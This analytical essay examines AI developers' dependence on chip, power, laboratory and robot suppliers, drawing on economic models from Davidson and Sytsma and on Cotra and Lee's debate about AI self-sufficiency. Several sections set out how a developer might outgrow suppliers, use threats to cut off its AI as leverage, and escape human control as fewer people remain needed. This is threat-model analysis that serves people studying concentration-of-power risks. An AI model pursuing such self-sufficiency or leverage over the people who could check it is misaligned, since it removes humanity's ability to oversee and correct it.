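A supplier that expected money to lose its value would want something else in return, such as shares in the developer or a copy of its best model. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking components from the leading country until it gave them access to the model's weights. A copy would remain useful after the supplier lost its leverage, if the supplier had chips to run it. But the developer's next model might soon make it obsolete.

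Kokotajlo also takes seriously a much faster route, in which AI designs microscopic machines that can build things, tests them in thousands of hired laboratories and starts production within three months. He puts the chance that this is possible at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5 per cent. Chip suppliers would then have no time to respond, and the laboratories might be the last outsiders able to stop it.

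### Building chip plants and power stations

Elon Musk's companies have the most ambitious plans to own what they need. SpaceX and Tesla plan to build Terafab, a Texas chip plant that would put manufacturing, packaging and testing on one site. The $16.8 billion price covers only the first phase, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) reports a target of a million wafers a month by 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. That is 12 million a year, compared with the roughly 17 million that all of TSMC's plants could make in 2024.

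If Terafab worked, it would free xAI from TSMC and the memory makers but make it more dependent on ASML. ASML has reportedly been told that the project may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030. At about $400 million each, 100 machines would cost $40 billion, more than twice the budget for the first phase. Over four years, that would be 25 machines a year, about half of the 48 that ASML delivered in 2025. ASML considers the plan so aggressive that it has left the order almost entirely out of its internal forecasts, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026).

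ASML was due to deliver Terafab's first machine at the end of 2026, but delivery moved to early 2027 because the test line was not ready. Musk hopes for volume production in the second half of 2028, a timetable that Tom's Hardware calls "highly aspirational" (*Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, gives a range of 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a chip plant. Counted from August 2026, that range would have Terafab opening between early 2029 and early 2033. Tesla is already talking to Intel about making its next AI chip if Terafab is late.

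OpenAI's plans are more modest. It designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, and TSMC is to make it. InternetUA's *OpenAI об’єдналася із Samsung для створення нового покоління чипів* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also working with Samsung on the next generation. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that OpenAI may install about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a leased data centre. OpenAI would then own the chip design but still depend on other companies to make the chips and provide the data centre.

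OpenAI seems to be designing its own chips mainly to save money. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the company's head of hardware, Richard Ho, about how controlling more of the hardware could lower running costs and improve performance. But if Samsung manufactured the next chip as well as supplying its memory, OpenAI would have a second foundry and depend less on TSMC.

Developers can own power stations much sooner than chip plants. Because of its turbines in Southaven, xAI already relies much less on utilities, though it still needs gas and permits.

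### When suppliers depend on the developer's AI

A developer could also deter whoever controls a chokepoint from using it, without taking it over. If TSMC relied on one developer's AI to tune its machines and find defects, the developer could threaten to switch that AI off.

A refusal by TSMC would take months to reduce deliveries, while a factory that lost the AI running its machines might have to slow down the same day. TSMC sells more than $10 billion of chips a month, so losing a fifth of its output would cost it at least $2 billion a month in sales. In the hypothetical dispute described earlier, retaliation on that scale made the supplier give way first.

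So far there is little sign of such dependence. InternetUA reports that in June Samsung let employees use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but only in the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances. A company that uses three rival products can drop one of them fairly easily. Suppliers could protect themselves further by running some models on their own computers, where a developer could not switch them off.

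These protections would weaken if one developer pulled far ahead. A chipmaker that refused to use the best AI might lose business to a competitor that accepted it, so each supplier would have a reason to become dependent on that AI even if all of them would be safer if they refused it. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so it could be more cautious than the memory makers.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

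If a developer had its government's support, the two could draw on the country's whole economy. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, examines how far ahead such a country could get without using force. He gives two arguments that the country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

The main argument concerns growth that keeps speeding up. Today countries of different sizes can grow at the same rate, so the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, and a larger economy may grow faster. Davidson uses the equation

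Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate is k × Y, so it doubles whenever output doubles. The table applies this to two groups of countries that start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and do not trade with each other.

| Growth of the larger group | Output of the larger group | Output of the smaller group | Larger group's share |
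| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Twofold | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| Tenfold | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Hundredfold | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70 per cent if AI gave it the kind of relative gain that Britain made in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

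No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have to reproduce ASML's EUV machines before it could expand chip production on its own. Davidson replies that if ending all trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could accept a temporary loss for lasting dominance, withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But the losses might not be equal. In 2025 China's restrictions on magnets halted production at foreign car factories while doing China little harm, and a leader without EUV machines could likewise lose more than the countries it had cut off.

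Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. The leader has to invent things, while others can copy them, train their own models on its models' answers, or take its robots apart to learn how they work. Much of the new technology would also start out abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might show a German company how to make robots with the company's existing machines, and those robots would be in Germany and make more robots there.

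To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson doubts it would do so by default, but can imagine a small group doing so after seizing power, or a bloc of democracies doing so against authoritarian states. Members of such a bloc might also hesitate because, if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

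His other argument concerns unclaimed resources, mostly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have an enormous economic advantage. If each country could claim only as much as its economy allowed, claiming these resources would make an existing lead permanent without increasing it. The first country to arrive would gain more if it could keep others out.

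Outgrowing the world would not guarantee control of it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it. Davidson responds that outgrowing the world would eventually bring the technology to disarm a nuclear rival, but this is even more speculative than the growth itself.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson considers this less likely for a company than for a country but still "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then it would need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before anyone else caught up. He values the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build its own.

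In his example, the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion.

He later decided that he had been too pessimistic, because the race would start after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots. He then thought the most plausible version involved a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at one month and kept falling. The doubling time has to keep falling because, if it stayed at one month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, 4 per cent of the world's total. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of capital, the company would pass the world's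 total of $400 trillion in about five and a half months. But if the first doubling took a year, the same path would take about five and a half years.

Davidson still thinks the company would probably fail. It could keep its technology secret more easily than a country could, because its managers decide what to sell. But existing suppliers might demand a large share of the gains, and the government would notice a private company building more industry than most nations own. *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is the least likely kind of AI project to escape state control, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force.

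### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma examines a similar question with a model of two economies, one ahead of the other in AI. The model tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. These gaps shrink as the follower copies the leader. They grow if better AI leads to wider use, and wider use improves the AI, faster than the follower can catch up. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

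β × ρ > c₁ × c₂

Here β measures how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. The gaps in quality and use would close by themselves at rates c₁ and c₂. In Sytsma's example of a lasting lead, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, so βρ is 0.81, far above c₁c₂ at 0.04. In an example where the lead fades, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps close at 0.25 a year, so βρ is 0.005, well below c₁c₂ at 0.0625.

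A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead. If the leader earns more from AI than its rivals do, it can spend more on scarce chips, which lets it use more AI and earn still more. Suppliers that sell to the highest bidder may therefore help the leader stay ahead.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with widely varying assumptions. The lead was temporary in about a fifth of the runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. These shares are not probabilities. Of the extreme results, 96 per cent came from runs in which better AI directly sped up further AI progress. Sytsma's choice of assumptions gave five-eighths of the runs this feature, so the model mainly shows what would follow from a software intelligence explosion, not how likely one is.

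The most useful results, shown in the table, are how often a response by the follower prevented a 100-fold gap. Sytsma took the runs that had ended in that gap and had the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own.

| Follower's response | When AI speeds up its own progress | When it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate limits on the leader's chips, supply chains and AI progress | 6% | 68% |
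| Strong limits of the same kind | 12% | 93% |
| Moderate limits on where the leader can sell its AI | 1% | 15% |
| Strong limits of the same kind | 1% | 19% |

Strong limits on chips and supply chains worked about 25 per cent of the time against self-accelerating AI when the follower acted earlier. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. The model also treats hardware as a single quantity, so it can't distinguish ASML from a power station, and it compares whole economies rather than a company and its suppliers. Still, the pattern fits the earlier comparison of software progress with a chip cutoff, in which chipmakers also had to act before the lead appeared.

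### Doing without people

Self-sufficient AI would end all dependence on human suppliers. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined this milestone by imagining that everyone on Earth suddenly died. To count as self-sufficient, the AI systems would then have to keep the power stations running, repair their robots, mine quartz, turn it into chips and continue expanding. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years and probably will be within ten. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 per cent.

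They disagree partly about how quickly companies would put capable AI to work. Cotra expects physical and regulatory obstacles to delay its adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because AI developers and chipmakers want to automate and can buy up slower parts of the supply chain. Lee gives more weight to the example of Starship, a company whose small robots deliver food along pavements. The robots seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't common. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

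Cotra and Lee also disagree about robot hardware. Lee doubts that today's humanoids could do most manual work even with perfect software, because human hands have far more touch sensors and finer control than robot hands. Cotra suspects that poor software is the bigger problem, as it was for driverless cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. She suggests asking whether a company with $100 million could build an excellent robot hand, to show whether engineers lack the knowledge or only a good reason to spend the money. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a great deal if people redesigned machines with larger knobs.

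Lee regards repair as a separate problem. A human body heals small injuries and can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use. Binder's imagined robot needed six weeks of work to pay for itself. If it broke beyond repair after one week, a robot economy would shrink however many its factories made, but weekly breakdowns would hardly matter if other robots could replace the broken part in an hour. Repair costs are therefore more informative than the number of robots sold.

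The knowledge of experienced workers is the obstacle most relevant to chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent which faults. Cotra expects that companies will train AI on that knowledge beforehand, since chip factories are so profitable, or that AI will become good enough to relearn it by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that chipmakers would gain much, because they have already automated most routine work.

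Cotra's reply is stronger if the chipmaker cooperates than if a developer is trying to replace it. TSMC could record its engineers' work and train AI on it. A developer without those records would have to learn by trial and error, and a complete chip process allows only about four rounds of tests a year.

### How many people would still be needed

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She can imagine a stage at which millions of robots do nearly all the work and only thousands of people handle what is left. Lee thinks that stage would still need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there to do the rest.

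They agree on an intermediate stage in which people with cameras and earpieces carry out an AI's instructions. Lee thinks such a society would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could take over completely, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

A developer could escape most human control well before it reached either number. No single group could stop it for long if it needed ten million people but could train a replacement for any of them in a week, whereas a thousand engineers whom nobody could replace would have a great deal of leverage. But Cotra points out that a small workforce would be easier to coerce or recruit.

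Lee's examples involve human engineers and businesses with modest profits, so they are weak evidence about much better AI with almost unlimited money behind it. But Cotra's ten years leave little time to automate mines and parts factories, whose owners have less to gain than chipmakers do, so full self-sufficiency within ten years seems possible but less likely than not.

### Estimates for each chokepoint

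The table compares replacement times at today's pace with those a developer might achieve once AI does most research. M marks facts and figures taken from records, past cases or estimates based on data, and J marks judgements. Replacement times are counted from when a developer begins building, so even before the transition begins, Terafab could shorten the time left for one chokepoint.

| Input | Who holds it | How soon a cutoff would hurt | Replacement at today's pace | Replacement with much better AI | What would end the dependence |
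| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New AI chips | TSMC and three memory makers (M) | About 16 weeks until deliveries fall (M), a year or more until the developer is far behind (J) | 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a plant (M), longer to match TSMC (J) | 2 to 5 years (J) | A rival chipmaker, or the developer's own plant, as good as TSMC (J) |
| EUV machines | ASML (M) | Years (J) | About two decades, judging by ASML's own work (M) | 3 to 10 years (J) | A rival machine or another way to print fine patterns (J) |
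| Electricity | Utilities, regulators and governments (M) | Minutes to days at a running site (M) | Under a year with portable turbines, about seven years for a grid connection in the busiest market (M) | Months to 2 years (J) | The developer's own power stations, if it can get fuel and permits (J) |
| Laboratories | Many contract laboratories (M) | Weeks (J) | Weeks to switch, 1 to 2 years to build (J) | Under a year (J) | Automated laboratories that the developer owns (J) |
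| Clinical trials | Regulators and hospitals (M) | At once for a new drug, hardly ever for AI development (J) | No substitute for the regulator; trials and review average 10.5 years (M) | 2 to 6 years per drug (J) | A change in the law (J) |
| Factories and robots | Many manufacturers, with Chinese firms making most humanoids (M) | Weeks to months, once the developer is expanding (J) | 6 to 9 months for a robot factory in China, two years or more in most Western countries (M) | Months for assembly, 2 to 5 years for parts and machine tools (J) | Robots that can build and repair robots (J) |
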